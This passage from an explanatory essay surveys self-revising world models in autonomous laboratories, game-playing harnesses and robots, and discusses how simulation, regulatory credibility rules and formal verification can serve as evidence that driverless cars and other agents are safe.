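where $\mu$ is the friction, $F$ the force of each finger and $W$ the cup's weight. The model has $\mu = 0.4$, $F = 5$ newtons and $W = 3$ newtons. The left side is 4, so the model predicts that the cup will hold, but it falls. The friction may be below 0.3, the force below 3.75 or the weight above 4, and the drop is equally good evidence for each.

Suppose the real cause is a worn motor that delivers only 3 newtons, but the system lowers its friction estimate to 0.25. The revised model correctly predicts that this cup will fall, so it passes a test that repeats the original failure. Once somebody replaces the motor, the model will wrongly predict that the cup will fall. Weighing the cup, or lifting another cup of known friction, would have helped find the real cause.

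### One complete loop at a synchrotron

CAMEO is a program that controlled X-ray measurements at a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays. Kusne, Yu and colleagues used it to look for a better optical memory material (*On-the-fly closed-loop materials discovery via Bayesian active learning*, 2020). Such memory stores data by switching a thin film between a disordered and a crystalline state, and works better the more the two states differ optically. The candidates were 177 spots on a wafer, each a different mixture of germanium, antimony and tellurium.

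CAMEO's model is a map that assigns each spot to a phase, meaning a particular arrangement of atoms. Material properties often change sharply at the borders between phases, so a good map narrows the search. To predict the phase of an unmeasured spot, the program links spots of similar composition and spreads the phases of measured spots along the links. Before the run, the researchers had scanned the wafer with light. CAMEO strengthened the links between neighbouring spots with similar spectra and weakened the other links.

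The program then chooses the measurement that should leave the fewest errors in the map. Suppose seven spots lie in a row with equal links, and measurements show phase A at the first and phase B at the last. The chance of phase B rises evenly across the five spots in between, from 1/6 to 5/6. Guessing the more likely phase for each would give 1.5 errors on average.

| Next spot to measure | Expected wrong guesses afterwards |
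|---|---|
| None | 1.50 |
| Next to a measured end | 1.00 |
| Second from a measured end | 0.83 |
| The middle | 0.67 |

The middle spot is the best choice because either result settles two other spots as well.

CAMEO next directs the beam at the chosen spot for 15 seconds and records how the crystal scatters the X-rays. Meanwhile, a human expert works out from the optical data how much the two states differ at that spot. The program adds both results to its database and redraws the map. The map starts with ten phase regions, but that number can rise or fall, so CAMEO can slightly change its model's structure as well as its values.

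Once the map is 80% converged, CAMEO starts looking for the best material. It fits a separate statistical model to each phase region, picks the most promising region and scores the spots there by

$$\mu(x) + \beta\,\sigma(x) + \gamma\, d(x).$$

Here $\mu$ is the predicted optical difference, $\sigma$ is the uncertainty of that prediction and $d$ is the distance to the nearest border between phases. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how much $\sigma$ and $d$ count. The uncertainty term makes the program more likely to try spots where its predictions are uncertain.

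CAMEO took 19 cycles and about ten hours to find a mixture with about three times the optical difference of a standard memory material, whereas measuring all 177 spots took about 90 hours. Kusne and colleagues built a switching device from the new material, and it could store up to 50% more distinct levels.

The live run was a single attempt and probably a lucky one. The researchers later used the complete measurements to simulate 100 runs from random starting spots. CAMEO came within 1% of the best material by its 20th measurement in 31% of these runs, while the best alternative method did so in 10%. CAMEO's lead over that method reached about 35 measurements, but 25 of those came from the optical scans made before the run began, so the loop itself accounts for only part of the lead.

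People had made all of CAMEO's samples beforehand, although Chu and colleagues describe it as synthesising each mixture before measuring it. This affects how well CAMEO fits the definition of an evolver, because pointing a beam at a spot is not meant to change it. CAMEO therefore revises a map of what is already there, which is easier than revising a forecast of what an action will do. It also goes straight from a new measurement to a new map, with no separate regression test.

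### The A-Lab and its disputed compounds

The A-Lab in Berkeley makes its own samples, mixing and heating powders to try to produce inorganic compounds that calculations predict to be stable. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. For each target, a model trained on published syntheses generates up to five recipes based on similar compounds. Robots weigh, mix and heat the ingredients, then grind the product and measure it with X-rays. Other models estimate from the X-ray pattern which compounds the product contains. If no recipe yields more than 50% of the target, a planning program generates new ones.

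The planning program relies on a growing list of reactions the laboratory has observed between pairs of substances. It recorded 88 during the reported run. If the first stages of a new recipe would only produce a mixture the laboratory has seen before, the program can predict the rest and skip the experiment. This removed up to 80% of the possible recipes for some targets.

The program also avoids intermediate products that leave little energy to drive the final reaction. One target, a calcium iron phosphate, formed poorly because the ingredients first turned into two very stable compounds, leaving only 8 millielectronvolts per atom for the last step. A different route left 77 millielectronvolts per atom and raised the yield by about 70%. The list of reactions is closer to a world model than CAMEO's map is, because it predicts what will happen when the laboratory heats two substances together.

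In 2023 the team reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) disputed this in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*. They examined those products and two more that the team had made with human help, and concluded that none of the 43 was a new material.

Leeman and colleagues mainly objected that the calculations ignore disorder by assuming that each element in a crystal has its own fixed positions. In real crystals, two elements often share the same positions at random, and the resulting compound may already be known. The group found that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered versions of the predicted compounds. X-rays may not distinguish the two versions if the elements have similar numbers of electrons. The group also judged that automated analysis of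 X-ray patterns was not yet reliable, and argued that a claim of discovery requires ruling out known materials that could produce the same pattern.

Gerbrand Ceder, the laboratory's leader, had replied to an early version of the criticism in December 2023, according to Chemistry World. He posted further data to support the identifications and accepted that a human could analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

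In January 2026, the journal published *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026), which explains that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The team also reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, and reviewers checked the results.

| | Reported in 2023 | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Made | 41 | 36 |
| Inconclusive | – | 4 |
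| Not made | 17 | 17 |

The missing target is a compound that had been in the training data by mistake. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a review from February 2026, still gives the old figures of 41 new compounds from 58 targets.

In the correction, the team largely concedes the point about novelty. The correction supports the team's claim that the targets were present in the samples, but partly because the corrected article also counts a partially disordered version of a target as a success. The two sides can therefore examine the same sample and disagree about whether the laboratory made its target.

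The A-Lab tried 353 recipes, and 30% of them produced their target. Of the 36 confirmed compounds, 30 came from the initial recipes, which were based on published work. The planning program improved the yield of nine targets, including six that the initial recipes had failed to produce at all. Learning from its own experiments therefore accounts for only about a sixth of the laboratory's successes.

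The dispute also shows a risk for any evolver. The laboratory uses the same models to judge from X-ray patterns whether a recipe has worked and to supply evidence for its list of reactions. If the models misread a pattern, the laboratory reports a false result and may also add a false reaction to the list, which can then rule out recipes that would have worked. Szymanski and colleagues consider the automatic readings generally reliable for the main compound in a sample but less so for mixtures.

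The researchers, not the A-Lab, worked out why the other 17 targets had failed. Eleven involved reactions that were too slow, one lost an ingredient to evaporation and one formed a glass instead of a crystal. In three cases, the calculated stability of the target was probably wrong, so no change of recipe would have helped. The last target was predictably unstable. The researchers reground some of the failed samples and heated them to higher temperatures, which produced two more targets. The A-Lab could not have tried this because its planning program had no such step.

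### A robot biologist and a robot that relearns its body

The idea of a self-running laboratory predates both projects. Chu and colleagues credit Adam, a "robot scientist" described in 2010, as the first machine to design and run experiments on gene function and revise its model from the results. A successor used the same cycle to improve a model of yeast biology. Another system, BacterAI, started with no biological knowledge, designed its own experiments and worked out from them which amino acids a microbe needs.

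Robots outside the laboratory have revised models of their own bodies. Chu and colleagues describe a robot that learns how its body moves from its own camera's video. When damage changes the robot's shape, its predictions stop matching the video, so it retrains the model and recovers the ability to walk. The retraining revises the model's parameter values. The model is a good example of a world model because it predicts the results of the robot's own movements. But a slippery floor might cause a similar mismatch, and retraining the body model in response would teach the robot something false about its legs.

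Chu and colleagues call self-revision established in science, partial in software, emerging in robotics and only an aspiration in social settings. One reason for the difference is that a system can tell what went wrong more easily in some fields than in others. An X-ray pattern usually narrows the possible causes of a failed prediction far more than a dropped cup does. When a person acts unexpectedly, the model may be wrong about that person's goals or about a social norm, or the person may have acted on a whim.

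### Newer laboratories, failure rates and transfer

Among recent autonomous laboratories, SPACESHIP comes closest to the definition of an evolver. It makes gold nanomaterials and learns which recipes work on its own equipment. Most autonomous laboratories start with limits that people have set from experience or from the literature. Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPACESHIP* that these limits can exclude recipes that would have worked, so their system starts without them. It predicts which conditions will produce a material, has robots test them, measures the results and updates the model it uses for these predictions. It switches between several probabilistic models as it refines the boundary of the workable conditions.

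In *Autonomous Synthesis of Nanoparticles with Target Scattering Patterns*, Anker, Jensen and colleagues (2026) aim for a chosen X-ray pattern instead of a named compound, which may avoid part of the A-Lab's trouble. Success means matching the pattern, so nobody has to identify the product first. However, different structures can give the same pattern, as Leeman and colleagues point out for powders, so a match does not guarantee a particular structure.

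Progress looks slower where a general-purpose agent has to operate the equipment. R&D World describes AutoLabs, a group of agents that turn a chemist's request into instructions for a robot and correct their own mistakes. The developers tested 20 versions ten times each on five experiments. In its final form, the system loaded correct instructions for four of the five every time, but the physical robot could fully carry out only two. AutoLabs is not an evolver, because it corrects its instructions rather than a model of chemistry.

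None of these reports shows how often a self-revision goes wrong. The A-Lab's figures give the failure rate of its recipes, not of its revisions. To measure the failure rate of its revisions, someone would have to check after each one whether the laboratory's predictions for new experiments had become better or worse. Even if a system made ten revisions and all ten helped, the true share of harmful revisions could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. If the developers described only the revisions that helped, their list sets no upper limit on that share.

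There is also little evidence on whether a revised model still works elsewhere. CAMEO is a modest positive result. Its developers tuned most of its settings on a wafer of iron, gallium and palladium, then used them unchanged on the memory materials. This shows that the method transferred, but the phase map did not need to. SPACESHIP gives a reason to expect difficulty, because it starts from the observation that workable conditions can shift with the equipment. A model it learns in one laboratory may therefore describe that laboratory's equipment as well as the chemistry of gold. A direct test would be to copy the revised model to a second laboratory and count how many experiments it saves there compared with starting from scratch.

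### Programs, notes and skills

Some well-known systems improve through their own trials without revising a world model. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, uses a language model to write variations of a program, scores them automatically and builds on the best. Chu and colleagues report that it improved on a method for multiplying matrices that had stood for 56 years, and beat the best known results on about 20% of a set of open mathematical problems. But they say it lacks the last stage of the loop, in which a system revises its model. That seems right, because the language model that writes the programs stays the same and makes no better forecasts afterwards, even though the programs improve.

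The survey applies this reasoning unevenly. It gives full marks to a system that evolves written constitutions for a simulated society and scores each by how stable the society becomes. This also appears to be a search for better text, since the score can improve even if nothing in the system predicts the society's behaviour more accurately. *The AI Scientist-v2*, which also gets full marks, designs computer experiments and writes papers about them. According to the survey's own text, its revision loop improves the paper rather than an understanding of the mechanism the paper is about.

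CodeIt is harder to classify. It retrains its language model on programs it found in its own searches, so the system itself changes and keeps the improvement. Chu and colleagues treat the network as an implicit world model of possible programs. But retraining might equally have produced a better policy, since the network became more likely to write useful programs but not necessarily better at predicting what a given program will do. Testing how well it predicts the output of programs before and after retraining would help settle the question.

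The same test applies to coding agents that keep notes and skills between tasks. A note that the test server rejects files over 10 megabytes is a prediction about the environment. If the agent wrote it after a failed upload, confirmed it with a second file and consults it next month, the agent has slightly revised its world model. A saved script that splits large files is a skill, which changes what the agent does without necessarily changing what it expects. The survey counts both as lasting updates, although elsewhere it recommends keeping the world model and the planner separate.

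Notes can also be wrong. If the upload failed because the network was down, an agent that never checks its note will keep splitting files for no reason. Chu and colleagues recommend storing evidence that someone could refute, such as the error code and the actions that led to it, in order, instead of a remark that the page probably didn't load.

### Games with unknown rules

Interactive games provide a common test with a count of failures, which the laboratory reports lack. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, puts an agent into games without telling it the rules or the goal. At each step the agent receives a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions. It has to discover what the coloured shapes represent, what its actions do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions it needs with the number people needed on their first attempt, and 100% means matching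 or beating people on every level. Random experimenting uses many actions, so an agent does better if it picks actions that distinguish between its hypotheses.

Schema, introduced in July, is a harness, meaning the software around a language model that controls what the model receives, remembers and does. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The language model first decides which parts of the picture are objects, then writes the rules of the game as a program. Schema tests this program against everything that has happened in the game so far, uses it to plan and revises it when a prediction fails.

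Suppose a square moves right in three trials, and the model writes the rule that pressing a key moves the square one cell. On the fourth press, the square stays put beside a grey block. The evidence now fits either a rule that the key works only three times or a rule that grey blocks stop the square. Moving the square away from the block and pressing the key again would distinguish the two. Each new version must reproduce the whole history, as in a regression test, so a fix for the fourth press cannot break the predictions for the first three.

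| 2026 | System | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March | Best leading model at launch | 0.51% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol with Schema, public games | 95.35% |
| July | Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with Schema, public games | 98.98% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's harness | 99.9% |
| December | Winner of the ARC-AGI-3 competition | 72.56% |
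| December | GPT-6.2 Astra, provider's adapter | 100% |

The first two scores and the 62.7% come from "semi-private" games, which are not part of the public set. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% without Schema. The scores with Schema are slightly inflated because Zeng and colleagues used a stronger model or setting to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, but this can hardly explain a rise from 13% to 95%.

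The harness matters a lot even for newer models. The standard one lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the same model's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness. So the ability to work out unknown rules belongs to the whole system, including the software that stores and tests the hypotheses. The best results in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) also depend on the set-up. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with a special adapter, while Tufa Labs reached 72.56% with an open-source system that can run offline.

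These scores show that current systems can infer unfamiliar rules about as efficiently as people, at least in games of this type. They are weaker evidence of lasting revision, because the language model's weights stay fixed in Schema and the rules of one game may not help with the next. The games are also software, so their rules can be written exactly in a short program, whereas the friction of a wet cup cannot. Testing a wrong hypothesis in a game wastes a few moves, but testing one with a robot or in a laboratory may break something.

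### Do revisable rules have to be symbolic?

Schema's success with written programs fits a broader argument by Chu and colleagues. They consider neural networks indispensable for predicting and simulating, but argue that a system needs explicit symbols to revise the rules themselves. In their example from physics, when Einstein's mechanics replaced Newton's, physicists changed a stated assumption about what stays the same for observers in relative motion and could work out the consequences. A neural network's assumptions are spread through its architecture and weights, so changing the architecture or the training may not change those assumptions predictably.

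A related argument concerns side effects. Suppose a small model predicts how far a cup slips as

$$\text{slip} = a + b \cdot \text{smooth},$$

where "smooth" is 1 for ceramic cups and 0 for paper ones. With $a = b = 1$, it predicts 1 mm for paper and 2 mm for ceramic. The paper prediction is right, but ceramic cups turn out to slip 6 mm. Training on the ceramic cups alone raises both numbers equally, to $a = b = 3$. The model now gets ceramic cups right and predicts 3 mm for paper cups, which it had right before. With a separate written rule for each material, a correction to one would leave the other alone.

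*A Proposal for Networks Capable of Continual Learning* (Erden and Faltings, 2025) argues that networks trained in the usual way cannot preserve old responses through an update. It proposes a different kind of model that can, though this model needs more computation and has some limits on what it can represent. In the cup example, an ordinary network could also avoid the damage by training on a few old paper-cup results along with the new ones, which would lead it to $a = 1$ and $b = 5$. Forgetting is therefore a reason to keep old data and run regression tests, but it does not prove that a network cannot be revised.

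Symbolic systems can also add hypotheses. *Continual learning and refinement of causal models through dynamic predicate invention* describes a method that builds and repairs a symbolic model while an agent acts, and invents new concepts when the existing ones are not enough. A robot with this ability might introduce "contains moving liquid" as a property of cups. But the invented concepts must be combinations of things the system can already describe, so the starting vocabulary people choose limits what it can discover.

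The strongest defense of neural networks is that the line between new parameter values and new hypotheses depends on the model. A formula with one number for friction cannot express sloshing water, but a large network with a memory of recent pictures probably can, even if nobody has thought of sloshing, and it may need only more training on half-full cups. Many revisions to such a network that look like a new theory from outside are ordinary parameter changes. The difficulty is finding the right change from a few failures without disturbing the rest of the model.

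There are signs of progress on this. ECMWF removed the false link between wet soil and rain, although people had to find the cause and choose the remedy. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes a method by Ying Wang and colleagues that lets a neural world model respond to mismatches during planning, for example when an object is lighter than expected. Other work addresses how evidence is chosen. According to IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026), Induction Labs trained a model on experience it had found through its own exploration, and the model outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on a held-out test of command-line work.

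On balance, the case for symbols is strong where people need to inspect a revision or confine its effects, but the case that revision is impossible without them is much weaker. The A-Lab's list of reactions is explicit and easy to correct, but it can still contain false entries, and the entries depend on neural networks that interpret X-ray patterns.

Several projects combine the two approaches. In *WALL-E*, a language model extracts rules from an agent's exploration and turns them into code, which corrects the language model's own predictions without retraining. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for Interactive World Modeling* that such hybrids are useful because language models make things up in unusual cases where an exact rule applies, while symbolic models cannot express much of what ordinary language can. But a hybrid makes it harder to find the source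 of a wrong prediction. If it predicts that a cup will hold and the cup falls, the written rule may be wrong, or the network may have mistaken ceramic for paper.

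## Using simulation as evidence that an agent is safe

Serious failures of a good agent are rare, so measuring how often they happen takes a great many trials. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, worked out what this means for self-driving cars. On American roads, about 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles that human drivers covered. If a driverless fleet had the same death rate $r$, its chance of covering $n$ miles without a death would be about $e^{-rn}$. For 95% confidence that the fleet does no worse than people, it has to drive far enough without a death to bring this chance down to 5%:

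$$n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{r} = \frac{2.996}{1.09\times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

A single death during testing raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes even more driving. A fleet that is really 20% safer would need roughly 5 to 6 billion miles for an even chance of demonstrating it. Kalra and Paddock concluded that existing fleets would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to cover such distances, so test-driving alone cannot establish safety before release.

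Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in American cities, reports nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles. That is plenty for measuring minor crashes but too few for assessing the death rate, which would take 275 million miles even if nobody died. That figure also assumes a single version of the software, and a company that keeps improving its software never collects that many miles on one version. In a simulation, each new version can drive billions of miles before release.

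Simulated miles cannot simply replace real ones in the formula, however. Suppose a car's true death rate is 2 per 100 million miles, and three quarters of those deaths happen in situations the simulator never produces or gets wrong. The simulated rate will be about 0.5, less than half the human rate. Running more simulated miles will make that estimate more precise but won't correct the error.

### The Waymo World Model

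Waymo introduced its world model in February 2026. The company further trained DeepMind's Genie 3 to produce lidar data (distance measurements made with laser light) as well as camera pictures. Waymo chose to build on Genie 3 because, it argues, a model trained only on a fleet's own recordings learns only from situations the fleet has encountered. Genie 3 learned from a huge and varied collection of videos, so the adapted model can also generate a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac or an elephant in the road.

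Engineers can control a scene by changing how the car drives, rearranging the road and other road users, or describing the weather and time of day in words. They can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have picked up. A more efficient version of the model simulates longer scenes, such as driving down a narrow lane with oncoming traffic.

Waymo uses the model to prepare its driving software for rare events and test it on them. It also uses the model to ask what would have happened in a recorded drive if the car had gone ahead instead of yielding, which is a counterfactual in Pearl's sense. The answer depends on how the other driver would have reacted, which the recording doesn't show.

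Waymo calls simulation one of three pillars of its approach to "demonstrably safe AI", but its announcement gives outsiders little evidence to assess. Visitors can watch the videos and explore some of the lidar scenes in 3D to judge whether they look convincing. Waymo doesn't include error rates, a comparison with real drives or a limit on how long a rollout stays reliable in the announcement. It also doesn't explain how much weight it gives simulated results when deciding whether to release new software.

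Some of these figures should be easy for Waymo to produce. It could start the model from the beginning of a recorded drive, feed in the car's real actions and compare the result with the rest of the recording. The simulated elephant would be harder to check, because Waymo presumably has no lidar recording of one. DeepMind had warned that Genie 3 could not reliably simulate several independent agents together. Waymo's extra training may have fixed this, but the announcement includes no test of it.

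### How regulators judge a simulator

In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that their system drives at least as well as a competent human. The evidence comes from simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, and the simulation tools must meet credibility criteria.

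The rules come in two legal forms. UN Regulation No. 185 covers the approval of vehicles in countries that recognise each other's approvals. The official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives governments six months to object. The regulation will therefore take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, and it won't take effect if more than a fifth of the parties object. UN News had expected it to enter into force within about a month. Countries may write the second form, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, into their own law, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. On October 15, officials held their first workshop on putting both into practice, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules.

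The EU has had its own rules since 2022, and they show in detail what a credibility assessment involves. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which the Commission has since amended, lists five properties of a simulation: what it can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, how sound its data and algorithms are, what training its users need, and whether it suits the intended test. Under the 2022 text, the manufacturer has to do the following:

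- Keep every version of the simulator that produced evidence, and be able to trace each result to its version and settings.
- Document the data used to validate the simulator, and how engineers adjusted the simulator to fit real measurements.
- Check the code for errors, and find out which inputs affect the results most.
- Compare simulated and real results, using measures such as speed, position and time to collision.
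- Estimate the uncertainty in the results and add a safety margin to match.

The manufacturer collects all this in a "simulation handbook". The approval authority reviews it and may run physical tests. The outcome is an envelope, the range of conditions in which simulated results may count as evidence. A simulator might qualify for dry motorways but not for snow.

Other engineering rules also address the credibility of simulations. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver assistance, has an annex on the subject. NASA's standard requires engineers to report a simulation's credibility on a scale from 0 to 4, according to ESRD's *Trustworthiness in Simulation*.

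The EU text sets no minimum accuracy for simulators. The manufacturer chooses the measures and the threshold, then shows that its simulator meets them. London, who works for a company that sells simulators, writes in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* that the UN's global regulation takes the same approach. London explains that the quality of a simulation must be in proportion to the risk, and suspects that regulators avoided a fixed threshold because simulators are so difficult to compare. That is a fair reason, but the lack of a fixed threshold leaves a lot to each authority's judgement. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) criticises the EU rules as general and qualitative, and finds that credibility assessments rely mostly on self-reporting by developers.

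### Applying the rules to a learned simulator

Regulators wrote these requirements with engineered simulators in mind, and some of them are of little use for a neural network. For example, code checks can catch a programming error that makes a car in a physics engine brake too hard, by comparing the engine's output with an exact solution. But a neural network's forecasts can be wrong even when its code is correct, because the mistakes lie in what it learned.

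A bigger difficulty is that a simulator must perform just as well in scenarios that weren't used to validate it. Video models often fail outside their training range, so a model's accuracy in simulating lorries is little reason to trust how it simulates an elephant. Other requirements are easy for such models to meet. For instance, a developer can repeat a random rollout exactly by storing the random numbers used to generate it.

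Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, point out that a learned simulator is itself unproven, whereas untrusted agents are normally tested in a simulator that is already trusted. They trace part of the problem to the training data. Most driving recordings come from people driving normally, so they contain few examples of a car that swerves late or brakes for no reason. An agent under test may do either, and the simulator then has little data from which to predict the result.

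To address this, they propose levels of evidence, labelled L0 to L4, that a developer works through one at a time. These levels are unrelated to the three capability levels of Chu and colleagues.

| Rung | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| Generation quality | The video looks realistic and stable |
| Action-robust | Different actions lead to correspondingly different futures |
| Envelope-declared | Forecasts hold within stated conditions and for a stated time, and the simulator refuses to judge anything else |
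| Failure-attributable | Engineers can tell whether the simulator or the agent caused a failure |
| Verdict-transfer-validated | Success in simulation predicts success in reality, within the stated conditions |

Oefinger and colleagues ran the more basic tests on two driving models, Vista and Epona. They gave each model 400 starting scenes and a manoeuvre to carry out, such as a left curve. A separate network then inferred the simulated car's movements from the generated video.

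| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet Video Distance (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Carried out the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Time before the average error exceeds half a lane | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista produced the better-looking video, but Epona followed commands better. This reversal could easily be a coincidence because only two models were compared, and Epona did slightly better on another quality score, which compares the paths of the simulated cars. The absolute figures are more worrying than the ranking, since a car braking hard from 50 km/h takes about 2.3 seconds to stop, and Vista drifts too far before then. A safety test most needs to get braking to a halt right, and both models were also poor at following commands to start or stop.

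To confirm that a simulator predicts deaths correctly, a developer needs data on real deaths, but the shortage of such data was the reason for using a simulator. Showing that the simulator ranks policies correctly is not enough, because its crash rates can still be far from the real ones.

Engineers can get around the problem by dividing the risk into parts that are easier to measure. Suppose a child runs into the road once in 10,000 miles of recorded driving, the car fails to avoid the child in one of 1,000 such events, and one in ten of those failures is fatal. Multiplying the three rates gives one death per 100 million miles. Only the second rate comes from the simulator, and engineers can check it with about 3,000 staged trials using a dummy. That is a lot of work, but far less than driving 275 million miles. The method covers only the dangers that somebody thought to include, and it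 works only if the staged events resemble real ones.

### When the simulator and the agent share their mistakes

A simulator can be accurate overall and still miss most of an agent's faults. Suppose an agent would make a dangerous mistake in 100 different situations. If the simulator is wrong in 5% of situations, and its errors are unrelated to the agent's, it will miss about five of those mistakes. But if the agent and the simulator learned from the same recordings, both will tend to be wrong in situations the recordings rarely cover. The simulator may then miss 60 of the 100 mistakes, even though it is still right in 95% of situations overall.

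For example, a fleet may have hardly any recordings of heavy snow, so its driving software never learns that falling snow can confuse the lidar, and its simulator generates snowy scenes with clean lidar data. The software then passes every simulated snow test, and the results show no sign of the problem.

A simulated test is more likely to mislead if the agent also trained in the same simulator. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) concludes that a model used to train a policy is not enough on its own to certify that policy, because training has already fitted the policy to the errors that the test is supposed to find. For example, if brakes work slightly better in the simulator than in reality, the policy will learn to brake too late, and a test in the same simulator will not reveal the problem.

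Starting from a general video model, as Waymo did, probably makes the simulator's errors less like the agent's. Internet video contains plenty of snow but very little lidar data, so the simulator's lidar output presumably depends on Waymo's own recordings. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) adds that large pretrained models make it harder to trace the cause of an error, which complicates any argument about the safety of the whole system.

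Developers can reduce the overlap by training the testing simulator on recordings the agent never used and by repeating important tests in a physics engine, which is likely to make different mistakes. They could also measure the overlap directly by planting known faults in a copy of the agent, such as a blind spot for cyclists at dusk, and checking what share of them the simulator exposes. That share gives a rough idea of how many natural faults the simulator would catch. I expect regulators would find it more useful than any realism score, but no published rules appear to require it.

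### Proving safety inside a world model

Simulation tests one scenario at a time. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes proving that an agent stays safe in every scenario that a world model allows. The approach uses a world model to describe how the agent's actions affect its environment, a safety specification to define unacceptable outcomes, and a verifier to prove that, according to the model, the agent meets the specification. The verifier may instead give an upper limit on the probability of harm.

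Take a car that must never hit a stationary obstacle. Its sensors detect obstacles 60 metres away, it reacts within half a second, and the world model assumes that it can slow down by at least 4 metres per second every second. At speed $v$, in metres per second, the car can always stop in time if

$$0.5\,v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 4} \le 60,$$

which holds up to 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. No amount of simulated driving could establish this so firmly, because the proof covers every speed up to the limit and every road that fits the assumption.

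An icy road does not fit the assumption. If the car can slow down by only 2 metres per second every second, it needs 110 metres to stop from 72 km/h. The proof is still valid, but it is about a world without ice. More generally,

$$P(\text{harm}) \le P(\text{harm} \mid \text{the model is adequate}) + P(\text{the model is inadequate}).$$

The chance that an agent acts unsafely is at most the chance that it does so in the model plus the chance that the model leaves out something important. A verifier can show that the first chance is as low as one in a billion, but if the second is 1%, the limit on the total is still about 1%.

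The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a related idea, Scientist AI, in 2025. The system would have no goals of its own. It would form theories about the world and use them to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer. One proposed use is as a guardrail for other AI agents. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action causes harm, and the action would go ahead only if that chance were low enough.

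The system is meant to consider many theories at once instead of settling on the best one. Suppose a kitchen robot is about to heat a jar. One theory, which has a probability of 0.9, is that the lid is loose and heating is harmless. The other, which has a probability of 0.1, is that the lid is sealed, in which case the jar bursts half the time. The first theory alone implies no risk, but averaging over both gives a 5% chance of an accident, so a guardrail with a limit of 1% would stop the robot. The guardrail would not catch this danger if none of the theories included a sealed lid.

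### Can anyone build or check such a model?

Both proposals need a world model that is right about everything relevant to safety, and there is reason to doubt that anyone can build one. Nobody knows how to write rules for much of what matters, such as how a crowd reacts to a driverless car or how a new chemical affects the body. If developers learn the model from data instead, they again face the problem of validating a learned simulator. A model detailed enough to cover a whole city would also be too large for people to read and check.

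*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* partly answers this by arguing that the model need not be complete. How much detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the agent will work. For the braking proof, the model can leave out politics and the weather in another country. Where details are uncertain, the model can allow for more outcomes than will really occur. A car whose model allows for ice everywhere can still be provably safe if it stays below about 52 km/h.

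However, if the model also allows for a pedestrian stepping out from behind any parked car, the provably safe speed on many streets is close to walking pace. People accept some risk to drive faster, so a useful specification would have to set an acceptable level of risk, and the model would then need realistic probabilities again.

An agent's world model can also be checked while the agent is working. A self-driving car, for example, can compare its predictions with what its sensors report and slow down as soon as they disagree. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* describes several robot systems that do this, including one that checks planned movements against a separately trained world model whose parameters stay fixed. Such monitoring helps when the first sign of trouble comes early and stopping is safe. It helps much less if the first sign is a collision, or if the agent has already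 sent an email or released a chemical.

Researchers have also started working on proofs with learned models. Oefinger and colleagues mention a project that verifies a vision-based controller by calculating every state it could reach in a deterministic world model. So using a learned model doesn't rule out a proof, but somebody still has to show that the model matches reality.

Simulation looks promising as evidence of safety for machines with a narrow job and well-understood physics, such as a robot arm behind a fence. For an agent that deals with people on the open internet, I see no convincing account of how anyone would build an adequate model.

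### Liability, disclosure and access

Suppose a driverless car passes every simulated test and then hits a cyclist carrying a ladder. The carmaker may have bought the simulator from another company, which may have built it on a third company's video model. The EU rules require the carmaker to explain why it trusts tools and data from outside suppliers. But type approval determines whether a car may go on sale, not who compensates the cyclist.

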